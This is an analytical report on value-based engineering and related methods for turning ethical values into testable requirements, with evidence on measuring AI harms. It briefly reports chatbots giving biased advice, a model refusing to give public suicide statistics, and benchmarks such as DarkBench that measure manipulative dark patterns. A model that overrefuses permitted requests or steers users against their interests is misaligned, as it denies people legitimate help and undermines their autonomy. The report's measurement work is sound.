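In the published result, students found ten harms each with value-based engineering (VBE) and none with ordinary development. The boldest claim for VBE, that it detects ten times more harm, misstates this difference as a ratio, which can't be calculated from a baseline of zero.

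The zero is due in large part to the instructions. For the roadmap, students had to list the characteristics a product should have, the technical capabilities behind them and any points suggested by competitors' products. For the utilitarian question, they had to identify "benefits and harms", and people name more harms when asked for them than when asked for features.

The coding also affected the result. If a student put encryption into the roadmap, the coders recorded it as an idea about the value of security. The student had presumably thought of a data breach, but the coders did not count the breach as an adverse effect. IT security was the most common value in the roadmaps, so the students had not ignored every risk.

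The fixed order is another problem, as Bednar and Spiekermann acknowledge. Anyone who returns to a product after several weeks and six more hours of teaching may have new ideas, whatever the teaching was about. Removing repeated ideas prevents double counting but does not remove this advantage. A fairer test would randomly assign students to answer either VBE's questions or one plain question, "What could go wrong, and for whom?", with equal time for both. A third group could use the hazard analysis that safety engineers already know. If the VBE group still found more harms, the moral theories would explain part of the difference.

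Even then, a count would treat all harms alike, so a doctor's envy of a better-ranked colleague would count as much as a missed diagnosis. Bednar and Spiekermann did not rate how likely or serious the harms were, and they concede that looking beyond known ethical issues involves some speculation.

### The missing environment

The students were weakest on the environment. Of the 1,264 ideas about values that came from the moral questions, 51% concerned individuals, 10.5% were social and 1.1%, or about 14 ideas, were environmental. The roadmaps contained no environmental ideas.

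The only environmental benefit the 2022 article mentions is a greener city, in which bikes replace cars for food deliveries. Its appendix shows that a quarter of the students who worked on the teddy bear also named environmental protection, but no telemedicine team did. Bednar and Spiekermann point out that the students could have considered the waste from digital toys or the carbon emissions of the AI features they wanted. They cannot tell whether the instructions or the moral theories led to these omissions.

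The social gap is smaller than the 10.5% figure implies, because about 19% of the ideas fell into mixed classes, and one of these, for values that are both social and individual, includes trust and helpfulness. The individual class is also too broad for a team that works with six categories of harm. It contains health, satisfaction and independence, so it combines physical harm, psychological harm and harm to freedom. The study therefore provides little evidence of how well the questions cover each of those three.

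A team that relies on the three questions alone will probably finish without any ecological requirements. *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* compares the students' ideas with the 11 themes that Jobin and colleagues found in published AI guidelines. The students had covered every theme for every product except environmental sustainability for telemedicine and transparency for the teddy bear. Both omissions matter, especially the second, since a smart toy may carry a microphone and a camera. Checking the ideas against the list of themes at the end of the exercise would have exposed both omissions.

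The same comparison also favours VBE because the students named 113 different values and virtues, far more than the list contains. But no group worked from the list, so nobody knows how many specific ideas it would have prompted.

### Two organisations that tried it

The telemedicine company was also a case study in applying the method, with less encouraging results. According to Spiekermann and Winkler, VBE came too late, because the business purpose was already fixed and management was willing to change it only to a limited extent.

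This would probably be difficult because of how the platform works. A general practitioner sees the patient online and then refers them to a specialist whom other doctors recommend. One worry was that doctors might recommend their friends. The company could audit the recommendations, but they are a large part of what it offers. If stakeholders objected to doctors rating each other at all, no added feature would satisfy them, and a method could find the harm without preventing it.

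The chief technology officer of Yoma, UNICEF's digital platform for young people, gave a more favourable account of the method. In a 2021 debriefing interview cited by Spiekermann and Winkler, he estimated that it would change 80 to 85% of the way engineers design a system. He said he would "definitely use it again" because it directed attention to what stakeholders value and away from a "founder-mentality".

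His praise carries some weight because he had seen the work from inside. But the percentage is one person's impression of how much the design process changes, and a process can change a lot without making the product less harmful. Spiekermann also conducted the interview herself, and people tend to be polite to the inventor of a method they have just tried. The figure may be more useful as a warning about cost, since Spiekermann and Winkler say that VBE often requires a different system architecture and that organisations applying it to an existing system must be prepared to invest heavily.

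### Faults in a live chatbot

Whereas the students had to imagine harms, *The Value of Gen-AI Conversations* looks for them in the records of a system already in use, a career-advice chatbot that a European public employment service launched in early 2024. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5 and drew on databases of jobs and training courses. Users soon complained of false information and gender bias.

The researchers obtained all 16,908 sessions from February and March 2024. Many were jokes or attempts to break the system. Filters reduced the set to 1,863 conversations. From these, the team selected 187 as ethically sensitive because the user had mentioned, for example, an illness, a disability, migrant status or money trouble. The 187 conversations contained 593 chatbot replies.

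The coders checked the replies against nine values, which the team had derived from a sample of the conversations. They noted 1,034 problems, which they reduced in a joint review to 585 problems of 32 types. Lapses of attention were the most common and affected about a quarter of the replies. For instance, the chatbot suggested teaching to someone who had just said they no longer wanted to be a teacher. It also recommended a career in dietetics to a user who had mentioned being overweight, and assumed that a user interested in nursing was a woman.

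VBE's vocabulary helped break a general complaint into faults that engineers can fix. The researchers argue that "gender bias" covered several problems here, including unfounded assumptions about users and inappropriate forms of address. Different faults also need different repairs. A stricter prompt may fix excessive familiarity, while a wrong telephone number may come from a database and need correcting there.

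These faults are real, but the harm to users is partly conjecture. The coders judged the effects from the text, and nobody asked the job-seekers whether the advice had hurt or misled them. Each coder worked on separate conversations, so there is no measure of how often two would independently find the same fault. The percentages apply only to the selected conversations, about 1% of all sessions, and to a model that is several generations old.

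The study also had no comparison method, although one was readily available because users could rate replies with a thumbs up or down. Checking whether most of the coders' 585 problems had received a thumbs down would have shown whether ordinary feedback was enough to find them or VBE found problems that feedback missed.

Reading conversations one by one can also miss harms that show up only across many of them. The chatbot might steer women towards lower-paid work on average without giving any single reply that looks wrong. To detect this, testers could send it pairs of questions that differ only in the user's gender and compare the salaries of the jobs it suggests.

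### Who produced the evidence

Nearly all of this evidence comes from one group in Vienna. Spiekermann helped to create the method, co-wrote the chatbot study and both articles on the students, and supervised Bednar's 2023 dissertation on the value-based approach, *Bridging ethics and technology design*. Spiekermann and Winkler state in their 2020 article that they conducted its case study themselves. Relying on one group is normal for a young method, and the group has been open about several of the weaknesses. But inventors know how to get the best out of their own method, and a team with only the standard to guide it may do worse.

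VBE also has only a handful of case studies, whereas Spiekermann and Winkler credit the older value sensitive design with over 200. More organisations have since adopted VBE. In 2024 the City of Vienna announced that it would use VBE to improve its citizen portal, Mein Wien, and in 2025 a European project applied the method to cultured meat and seafood. As of October 2026, no measured results from the portal appear to be public, so for now these projects show interest in VBE but not its effect.

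### A study that would settle it

To find out whether VBE reduces harm, researchers would have to follow products after release. If several companies wanted to build a home assistant like Ilse's, researchers could randomly assign their design teams to use VBE or a good conventional risk analysis, with the same budget and deadline. They would then place the finished devices in randomly chosen homes for a year and record missed doses, money lost to fraud, distress, visits from friends, delivery trips and unwanted entries. The people collecting the data should not know which design method each team used.

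If one household in ten suffered a serious harm with conventional devices and VBE halved that rate, the trial would need about 430 households in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. This assumes that households are independent, but those with the same device share its faults. With one device per method, the trial would compare two devices and provide little evidence about the methods, however many households took part. The trial would probably need dozens of design teams in each group, which may explain why nobody has run it.

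A cheaper study could at least test whether the predicted harms are real. Before a product launch, one outside group would use VBE to list possible harms, and another would use a conventional risk analysis. Both lists would stay sealed for a year, and researchers would then compare them with complaints, accident reports and interviews. Suppose the VBE list had 54 harms, of which nine occurred, and the conventional list had 12, of which eight occurred. VBE would have found one more real harm but raised 41 more false alarms. The extra false alarms might be acceptable if the additional harm was a death, but not if it was a dull reminder tone.

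The lists have to stay sealed because a company that reads them may prevent some of the harms, and a correct prediction would then look like a false alarm. Researchers should still tell the company at once about any harm that could kill or seriously injure someone, and analyse those cases separately.

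## What other methods produce requirements that can be checked?

Nobody has yet shown that VBE makes products safer, so a company has good reason to compare it with other methods before choosing one. Several of these also turn what people value into something a tester can check. They differ most in how much of the work a computer can do.

### Value sensitive design

Value sensitive design is the older method that the IEEE 7000 working group built on. A team starts with a technology, the setting in which people will use it and everyone it affects. *Personalised care, youth mental health, and digital technology* describes three kinds of investigation, which the team repeats as the design develops:

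- In conceptual investigations, the team identifies the stakeholders and works out what their values mean for this product.
- In empirical investigations, it studies how stakeholders understand those values in practice and what they would give up when values compete.
- In technical investigations, it examines which features support or hinder the values, and then builds and evaluates designs.

For Ilse's home assistant, interviews might show that she doesn't mind her daughter knowing when she gets home but does mind her knowing who visits. The team might then find that each visitor has a key code and that the lock records which code opened the door. One requirement could be that the log shows the time of each opening but not the code. *About VSD*, a summary by the method's developers, distinguishes designers' own values from those a technology explicitly supports and those of stakeholders.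 For example, the engineer who put the codes in the log may have valued complete records.

Van de Poel's hierarchy of values, norms and requirements belongs to this tradition. In slides for KNVI, a Dutch association of information professionals, he distinguishes between conceptualising a value and specifying it. Conceptualising clarifies what the value means in general, while specifying makes it concrete enough to guide decisions in one context. A philosopher can do much of the conceptualising alone, but specifying privacy for a door lock requires knowledge of locks.

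A team can also read the hierarchy upwards, which IoF2020 recommends for systems that already exist. Suppose the assistant is on sale and keeps its door log for 90 days. The team asks what norm this serves (relatives should be able to check that the customer came home) and what value the norm supports (safety). If no feature serves privacy, the team has found a gap. Neither direction gives a unique answer. *Value Sensitive Design to Achieve the UN SDGs with AI*, which uses elderly care robots as its case, stresses that the right combination of values, norms and requirements changes with the context. A tester can therefore confirm that the log omits the codes, but not that this was the best way to respect Ilse's privacy.

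Batya Friedman and colleagues offer designers a list of 13 values, including privacy, calmness and environmental sustainability, while other researchers prefer to ask stakeholders what they value without giving them a list. Umbrello and van de Poel (2021), in *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles*, see risks in both approaches. They want AI designers to supplement what stakeholders say with established AI principles. The Viennese results support this advice, since the students rarely thought of the environment.

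Umbrello and van de Poel also explain why one check before release is not enough for a system that learns. They imagine a tax office that wants an algorithm to select returns for inspection without bias. Its designers can require that the system not use ethnicity, or postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. Anyone can check this by looking at the inputs. But the system may still learn a biased rule, and inspecting the network may not reveal it. Umbrello and van de Poel therefore add norms for the process, such as introducing the system in small steps and monitoring it throughout its life. A requirement on the outputs would also help, such as a limit on how much the rate of wrongful selection may differ between groups, which testers can measure without understanding the network.

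### Values that a computer can score

Researchers who build artificial agents use "value engineering" in yet another sense, to mean representing values and norms formally so that a computer can process them. Some presented their work at VALE, a 2023 workshop in Kraków. *Values, Norms and AI* (Steels, 2024) introduces the workshop's vocabulary, which adds outcomes (what actually happens) to values and norms.

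A system is norm-aware if it explicitly represents a norm, and norm-aligned if its outcomes follow the norm. Steels's example of awareness without alignment is someone who knows about red lights but drives through one because he is in a hurry and sees no cars coming. A medicine drawer that opens only for the right code is norm-aligned without being norm-aware, since it complies with a norm about medicines but doesn't represent any.

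Explicit norms let a system explain its decisions, for example by showing a blocked user which community rule they broke. But finding a norm in the code does not show that the system follows it, so a requirement should specify outcomes.

Noriega and Plaza, in *On Autonomy, Governance, and Values*, divide the work into choosing values, embedding them and assessing the result. They illustrate this with a city's water use. The policy's designers and stakeholders choose values such as sustainability and fairness, then interpret each as something measurable. For example, sustainability might become a target for average water consumption per person. Next they choose instruments to influence behaviour, such as building standards, subsidies for water-saving devices or a publicity campaign. To assess a policy, they simulate the city with software agents that represent households, each with its own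 values. They then compare policies by how well they achieve their goals, what they cost and how acceptable they are to each stakeholder.

The assessment needs a satisfaction function, which turns a state of the simulated city into a score for one value, and an aggregation function, which combines the scores. Suppose the sustainability score is 1 when consumption is 100 litres per person a day or less, 0 when it is 200 litres or more, and falls evenly in between. Consumption of 130 litres then scores (200 − 130)/100 = 0.7. The table compares two policies, also with invented numbers.

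| Policy | Sustainability | Fairness | Average | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher prices | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.3 |
| Subsidised devices | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.5 |

Higher prices rank first if the aggregation function takes the average score, and subsidies rank first if it takes the lowest. The computer does the arithmetic correctly either way, but people have to choose the function. Noriega and Plaza say more research is needed on how to aggregate values and on whether values share a common measure at all.

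The approach also assumes that people can tell how far a value is satisfied by observing the state of the world. Noriega and Casanovas, in *From the Pascal Wager to Value Engineering*, use this assumption to connect values with harms. They argue that if engineers can objectively assess how well a system is aligned with a value, they can also assess how well it avoids a risk. Any category of harm could then become a formal design target, but only if the assumption holds. It holds for litres of water but is shakier for freedom. A power over Ilse's door that her daughter never used would not appear in a record of events, so the modeller would have to think of including it in the description of the state.

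### Rules with triggers and exceptions

SLEEC rules (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) specify how a system should respond in particular situations. To write them, ethicists, lawyers, engineers and users start with principles from laws, standards and professional codes. They choose a practical stand-in for each principle (for autonomy, this could be asking for assent) and base the rules on it.

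Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, apply this to a prototype robot for people with mild cognitive and physical impairments. One of its rules is:

`when MealTime then InformUser within 10 minutes unless userOccupied then RemindLater`

Mealtime triggers the rule, and the response is to tell the user. The exception, which specialists call a defeater, applies if she is busy. Two other rules cover emergencies.

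| Trigger | Response | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke alarm | Call emergency support within two minutes | None |
| Person on the floor | Call emergency support within four minutes | If she does not assent, make no call for four minutes |

Each rule is sensible by itself, but the two can conflict. Suppose the user falls at noon and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds at 12:01. The smoke rule requires a call by 12:03, but the fall rule forbids one before 12:04.

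To find such cases, software translates the rules into logic and searches for a timed sequence of events in which the robot obeys all of them. If it proves that no such sequence exists for some possible situation, it reports a conflict and identifies the rules responsible. One tool compares rules in pairs, while LEGOS-SLEEC examines the whole set and can also show that rules are too strict. It found that the fall rule would stop the robot from calling for help when someone has fainted and urgently needs it, because a person who has fainted cannot assent.

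Calinescu and colleagues change the fall rule so that the user's refusal counts only if she is responsive. This is clearly right, although the robot must now be able to tell whether she is. They also shorten the ban on calling from four minutes to one. This removes the conflict with the smoke rule, but a conscious user who says no is unprotected after the first minute, when the rule neither requires nor forbids a call. The stakeholders could instead keep the four minutes and let a smoke alarm override the refusal. People have to decide how long a refusal should last, even when software finds the contradiction.

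Exceptions can have their own exceptions. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) gives the example of a robot that opens the curtains on request. If the user is undressed, it refuses and explains why, unless she is highly distressed, in which case it opens them. Earlier work read "unless" as a logical "or", which makes such chains ambiguous. If the curtains are closed and the user is undressed but calm, the reading "open, or undressed, or distressed" is true, while the reading "open or undressed, and open or distressed" is false. The paper therefore uses a fixed structure in which each exception has its own response.

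Once the rules are consistent, another tool can check a model of the robot's design against them. In one example, the engineers had accidentally made the robot finish its current task before dealing with an emergency. The tool produced a sequence in which the user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients and the call comes after five minutes, one minute too late.

However, the tool checks the model, not the physical robot. If the camera misses a fall, the software never registers the trigger, so the robot can do nothing and still comply with the rule. For this reason, *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023), which puts the rules into a form that standard solvers can process, still calls for a comprehensive ethical review of the whole system.

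### A patient who changes her mind

Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026) examined whether finding conflicts helps people settle them in *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*. Their February 2026 case study is a network of body sensors that monitors a patient's vital signs and detects emergencies. The patient can consent to full or partial monitoring and change her choice later.

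The researchers described the system's goals, including respect for consent, and broke them down into tasks. Software translated the tasks into SLEEC rules, and LEGOS-SLEEC found a conflict between two of them. One rule requires outdoor tracking to be under way within 300 seconds of starting. The other prohibits tracking the patient outdoors once the system has switched to partial monitoring. If she goes for a walk and changes her consent two minutes later, the system cannot obey both rules and gets stuck.

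Two requirements experts and the system's engineer then negotiated a solution. The engineer said stopping the sensors would undermine the system's main function. The three agreed to anonymise the data and change how the system transmits it, and removed the rule against outdoor tracking.

Silva Junior and colleagues call the evaluation preliminary. The diagnosis gave three specialists something definite to discuss, but one session with no comparison group cannot show that it improved their decision. The decision itself is troubling because the sensors still measure the patient on her walk even though she has restricted her consent. Anonymity may satisfy some patients, but not those who want no measurement. It could also make it harder to send help to the right person.

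No patient took part in the negotiation. The researchers distinguish fixed constraints, such as safety and certification, from values such as autonomy and privacy, which people may trade off within limits. But they trace the consent goal partly to data-protection regulations, so a lawyer might have objected to giving it up in a negotiation. Deleting the rule that protects the weakest party is an easy way to make a set of rules consistent, so a consistent set may still be unfair.

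### Arguing that a system is acceptable

A safety case is a type of assurance case, which has a main claim at the top, narrower claims below it and evidence at the bottom. Britain's offshore industry formally adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988.

*A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2023) extends the method from safety to ethics. The main claim of the argument becomes that using a system is ethically acceptable in its setting, meaning that nobody affected could reasonably reject the decision to deploy it.

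They illustrate the argument with an imaginary robo-taxi service that takes passengers from a city's main station to places within a five-mile-wide area. The team describes the service, identifies the groups it affects and gathers evidence to fill in three tables:

- The benefits table covers gains such as easier travel for passengers and cleaner air for residents.
- The table of remaining risks includes injury, anxiety, loss of privacy, economic exclusion and environmental damage.
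- The autonomy table covers manipulation, deception, lack of consent and cars that nobody can stop. It also covers cars that ignore what passengers care about, for example by picking up a drunken stag party when someone is travelling alone at night.

The team then compares the tables to see whether any group is treated unfairly. For example, pedestrians might bear a risk without benefit, or taxi drivers might lose their jobs without compensation. If nobody can correct this by changing the design, the service or its surroundings, Porter and colleagues assume that deployment is unacceptable, however large the total benefit. Experts and representatives of the affected groups discuss the remaining trade-offs. An independent participant, such as an ethicist, keeps the discussion focused on what the team could justify to everyone.

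The output is mainly an argument, but the discussion can also produce checkable requirements. Residents might accept the taxis only if the council publishes air-quality data and reconsiders the service when air quality falls below an agreed level. Porter and colleagues do not want anyone to automate the argument or treat it as a checklist. They concede that the argument still lacks measures of non-physical harm and limits on how much of that harm is tolerable, so a well-structured argument could rest on weak evidence.

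### How they compare with value-based engineering

| Method | Who supplies the values | How conflicts come to light | What a machine can verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| VBE | Stakeholders, with additions from law and philosophy | People notice them when they rank values or monitor the product | Some individual requirements |
| Value sensitive design | Stakeholders, sometimes with a starting list | People notice them during the investigations | Some individual requirements |
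| Formal value engineering | Designers and stakeholders of one system | Scores for different values diverge | How well a simulated or real system scores |
| SLEEC rules | Published principles, experts and users | Software finds them | Whether the rules are consistent and a design model obeys them |
| Ethics assurance | Fixed principles, which affected groups help to apply | People compare the three tables | Some of the evidence, but not the argument |

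VBE is better than SLEEC rules for finding out what a system should be for. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) points out that SLEEC rules govern responses to particular conditions, not a system's overall objectives. For example, a SLEEC team could write excellent rules for a robot that delivers Ilse's groceries without learning that she enjoys walking to the shop.

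SLEEC tools are better than VBE at finding contradictions. Ilse's assistant must call a contact if she leaves a dose in the tray for an hour. Suppose the team adds that it must not tell anyone about her medicines without her consent. If she withdraws consent and then forgets a dose, the assistant cannot meet both requirements. A VBE team might notice this conflict when it compares health with privacy, or only after a customer complains. SLEEC software could find it before anyone builds the device. Writing formal rules also exposes vague terms. The requirement for Ilse's door has an exception for emergencies, and to turn it into a SLEEC rule, the team must decide what the assistant has to detect to recognise an emergency.

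The methods can therefore work together, with VBE used to find the values and SLEEC tools to check the requirements. The company would still have to test the device, because formal verification covers every sequence of events in a model but doesn't check the real microphone and lock. Tests check the real device, but only in the cases that testers try.

### Who can change the rules?

Putting explicit values into machines could give more power to the people who write those values. Steels thinks the biggest danger may be an increase in technocratic control. He argues that parliaments deliberately leave laws partly ambiguous so that courts can apply them flexibly and adapt them as society changes. If engineers encode a norm without that flexibility, a machine may keep applying it after the reasons for it have disappeared.

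He also objects to keeping values hidden. Owners of AI systems can now change the underlying norms at will, and new training data can change them without anyone noticing. If the norms were explicit, people could at least inspect and dispute them. But he advises against deploying value-aware AI until its designers know how to preserve flexibility, privacy and self-determination.

This concern is more pressing because, as Calinescu and colleagues note, operators can change a robot's rules without fully retraining it, for instance when emergency procedures change. A company could also change overnight who may open its customers' doors. Ilse's contract should therefore require her agreement before any new rule about her door takes effect, and give her the phone number of a person who can suspend a rule that does not fit her case.

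## How can each kind of harm be measured?

Researchers have proposed hundreds of ways to measure whether an AI system is ethical, but few show whether it has harmed anyone. In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) examined 791 measures from 257 peer-reviewed computing papers. They collected papers until February 2024, selecting those that proposed a measure for one of the 11 principles in Jobin's survey of AI guidelines. They then worked out what each measure assesses, what danger it signals and which harm could follow. Two of them coded the first 100 measures independently. The lead author then coded most of the rest, so the classification depends partly on one person's judgement.

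They add two terms from safety engineering to the chain that leads from hazard to harm. An attribute is an observable property of a system or one of its parts, and a criterion is the limit the attribute must stay within to avoid a hazardous state. In the care home, the attribute could be how often the robot misreads a prescription, and the criterion could be at most one misreading in 10,000 prescriptions.

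Most of the measures are taken near the start of this chain. About 57% observe the model and 43% its output, while only 25% observe how people interact with the output (a measure can count more than once). Rismani and colleagues found no case where anyone had traced a measurement of a component to a harm that users experienced. Only 27% of the measures came with a criterion, and few of the papers that gave one discussed where the limit should be.

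Fairness, transparency, privacy and trust account for about 90% of the measures. These mostly cover familiar hazards, such as unequal error rates or leaked data, and rarely cover hazards that arise between parts that each work as intended. For example, the robot might read every prescription correctly but leave allergy checks to the nurse, who assumes that the robot does them. The review found no measures of violence that technology makes easier, or of cultural, economic or political damage to society. It also excluded robots and vehicles, so evidence on physical harm has to come from other sources.

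### Crashes and injuries

Driverless cars are probably the best-measured source of physical harm from AI, because their crashes can be compared with those of human drivers. Until 2025, American operators had to report even scrapes that a human driver would never mention to the police. To make the figures comparable, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the description of each of 736 crashes and kept the 22% that they judged a reasonable person would have reported. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers.

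Only Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had published the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. Its cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Both rates exclude motorways.

Waymo's *Safety Impact*, a page of the company's own results, covers 271.3 million miles up to June 2026. It reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and Teoh and colleagues found 81% fewer. The underlying rates differ a lot, with Waymo comparing 0.67 injury crashes per million miles with 3.77 for human drivers, and Teoh and colleagues comparing 0.28 with 1.49. Waymo counts minor injuries that the other study left out, and raises the human figure to allow for unreported crashes. The two methods give nearly the same ratio, which is reassuring, but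 both rely on Waymo's mileage and its own crash reports.

The main weakness is those reports, because the operators write the crash descriptions in them. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) had a language model classify the descriptions. In 26 crashes, the points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven that way. Jang thinks the model tended to adopt the operators' framing. Teoh and colleagues read the descriptions themselves and may have noticed more, but they call their judgement subjective.

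Crashes of driverless cars injure fewer people partly because some of the cars are empty. About half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied had nobody inside. In Jang's comparison, 28% of crashes of driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66% for human-driven cars. The share was 44% when the driverless car had passengers, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. Whether this is a flaw in the measure depends on the requirement. A city that wants fewer injuries can count empty cars as an advantage, unless they add to traffic, but a passenger wants to know the risk in an occupied car.

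Beating the average driver is also a modest standard, since the average includes people who drive drunk. The care home could still copy the design by recording its nurses' medication errors for a few months before the robot arrives.

### Replies to people in distress

Chatbot developers publish results on how their models answer people in a mental health crisis. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes guides, reviewed by outside experts, to good and bad replies. OpenAI tested two versions of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations of each kind, and an automatic grader scored the replies. OpenAI also estimated how much less often poor replies occurred in actual use.

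| Conversation | Good replies, August 2025 | Good replies, October 2025 | Fall in poor replies, test | Fall in poor replies, actual use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 27% | 92% | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% | 97% | 94% | About 80% |

On OpenAI's test, poor replies for psychosis and mania fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%. OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to cause failures, so these failure rates do not apply to ordinary use. The reduction in ordinary use, which a user would care about more, need not be 89% either.

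Psychiatrists and psychologists also reviewed more than 1,800 replies and found 39 to 52% fewer poor ones than from GPT-4o, an older model. The reviewers agreed with each other on only 71 to 77% of the replies, so a lead of a point or two means little. The main weakness of all these figures is that they measure only the quality of replies, not how the users were doing a week later.

Other tests are less encouraging. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) tests chatbots with simulated teenagers who differ in how much they disclose and whether they accept help. The chatbots failed 43.3% of the applicable safety checks, and 24.9% when given a prompt written with teenagers in mind. Even with that prompt, they failed 52% of the checks on indirect signs of suicide risk. In *K-Bench* (2026), whose scoring was calibrated with clinicians, the leading models assessed several kinds of risk consistently, while weaker models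 often failed to explore risk.

A test also has to penalise excessive caution, or a chatbot could pass by refusing to talk. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) describes a RAND study in which Google's Gemini would not say how many people die by suicide in the United States each year.

Companies that build on someone else's model should test their own product. Anthropic runs its self-harm evaluations without the system prompt, the standing instructions that a product adds to a model. In 2026 Anthropic reported that its new models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. It addressed this largely by changing the system prompt of its own chat service. If the maker of Ilse's home assistant used one of these models, it would get the model without that prompt.

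### Losses and unequal treatment

Insurance claims are a useful measure of economic harm because someone has put a price on the loss. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a comparison over 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which Waymo's property damage claims were 88% less frequent than those of drivers in general and 86% less frequent than those of drivers of the latest cars.

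But people do not claim for losses they are unaware of or that no policy covers, so few of a shopping assistant's mistakes would reach an insurer. The maker of Ilse's assistant could instead compare customers who have the device with similar people who shop for themselves, adding up each group's losses from wrong orders, overpayments and fraud per €1,000 spent. One large fraud could dominate the average, so the company should also report how many customers lost more than, say, €100. This comparison would measure actual losses, whereas having staff pose as fraudsters tests one way they could happen.

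Researchers have many measures of unequal treatment for assessing social harm. Rismani and colleagues cite a common rule of thumb that a disadvantaged group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the most advantaged group's. If a lender approves 60% of one group and 45% of another, the ratio is 75%, so the lender does not meet the rule. The ratio does not show whether the lender refused the right people.

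It can also hide rare failures. Suppose the care robot gets one handover in 10,000 wrong for most residents and two in 10,000 for residents with a foreign accent. The success rates are 99.99% and 99.98%, so their ratio is almost 100%, although the second group has twice the error rate. The home should compare failure rates instead, but it would need about 235,000 handovers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At 200 handovers a day across both groups, that would take more than six years. It would be quicker to measure an attribute earlier in the chain, such as how often the robot mishears each group, because mishearing is more frequent and may happen in one sentence out of 20.

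Effects on relationships are harder to measure. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of its users in a given week show signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT. The estimate is based on users' messages, which may not show whether they see less of their friends. There seems to be no sound measure yet of damage to institutions. Developers do test replies about elections, and Anthropic reports fewer poor replies from Claude Opus 5 than from the model before it. But a misleading reply is a hazard, and nobody can tell from the reply alone what effect it has on an election.

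### Energy and emissions

Unlike most measures of other harms, measures of ecological harm usually cover whole systems. Rismani and colleagues found 17 measures of sustainability, and 15 of them cover whole systems, usually by estimating energy use or carbon emissions. The energy per query is the power a computer draws divided by the number of queries it answers per second. A server that draws 1,000 watts and answers two queries a second uses 500 joules, or about 0.14 watt-hours, per query. If the electricity causes 400 g of CO₂ emissions per kilowatt-hour, each query causes about 0.06 g.

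These numbers are invented. A real figure depends on what the company includes, and could be much lower if it leaves out training, cooling or the manufacture of the hardware. The figure may also cover the wrong part of the system. If a delivery van emits 200 g per kilometre, a five-kilometre trip for Ilse's groceries emits as much as 18,000 such queries, so the requirement for her assistant is about deliveries.

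Energy and carbon figures measure pressure on the environment, not damage to it. To find out whether a data centre has harmed a river, an ecologist would have to count the river's fish before and after the centre opened, and do the same in a similar river without a data centre.

### Freedom to decide

Two benchmarks from 2025 test whether chatbots respect users' freedom. One of them, *DarkBench*, contains 660 prompts meant to provoke six "dark patterns", tricks that steer users against their own interests. Some prompts were written by hand and others were generated by language models. *DarkBench* put them to 14 models, and another model judged the replies.

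*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) also uses simulated users and model graders, to test six behaviours that affect people's control over their own decisions. It found low to moderate support for human agency. Anthropic's models gave the most support overall but did worst at avoiding value manipulation. A company that chose a model by its total score could therefore pick one of the weakest on the behaviour it cared about most.

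Developers have since replaced the models tested, so the scores are out of date. Both benchmarks also grade text rather than decisions. Some measures in Rismani and colleagues' review do cover decisions, such as how often people follow a system's suggestions. A high rate may only mean that the suggestions are good, so comparing the rates for right and wrong suggestions would be more informative. If people accept 90% of the right ones and 85% of the wrong ones, they have almost stopped judging for themselves.

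For locks and cameras, as with the care home's garden door, inspection works better than any benchmark.

### How many trials without a failure?

Most of these measures estimate how often something goes wrong. If a requirement sets a limit, such as fewer than one failure in 1,000 cases, testers have to know how many trials to run. A system that fails in exactly one case in 1,000 has a chance of 0.999^n of completing n independent trials without a failure. To rule it out with 95% confidence, that chance must be at most 5%:

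0.999^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

About 3,000 trials without a failure are therefore enough. If testers see one failure, they need about 4,700 trials in total. For other small limits, they can divide three by the limit to find how many trials without a failure they need, which gives the 30,000 handovers in the care home's contract.

Even a good system can be unlikely to pass this test. One that fails in one case in 2,000, half the allowed rate, would complete 3,000 trials without a failure only 22% of the time. To pass 19 times out of 20, a system would have to fail in no more than about one case in 58,000.

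The trials must also be independent. Suppose testers write 60 situations and have a language model rephrase each one 50 times. If the system responds the same way to every version of a situation, the 3,000 tests count as only 60 trials. A perfect result then shows only that the system fails in fewer than about one situation in 20.

Fatal crashes are so rare that comparing their rates takes a very large number of miles. In Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers were involved in 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles. Waymo had none in 50 million miles, but at the human rate it would have had about a one in three chance of the same result. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower, Waymo would need about 136 million miles with no fatal crash, 215 million with one or 286 million with two. Its 271 million miles would be enough if they included at most one fatal crash, provided that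 the human rate also holds for the places and years added since. Waymo's summary figures combine deaths with serious injuries, so they do not show whether its fatal crash rate is lower.

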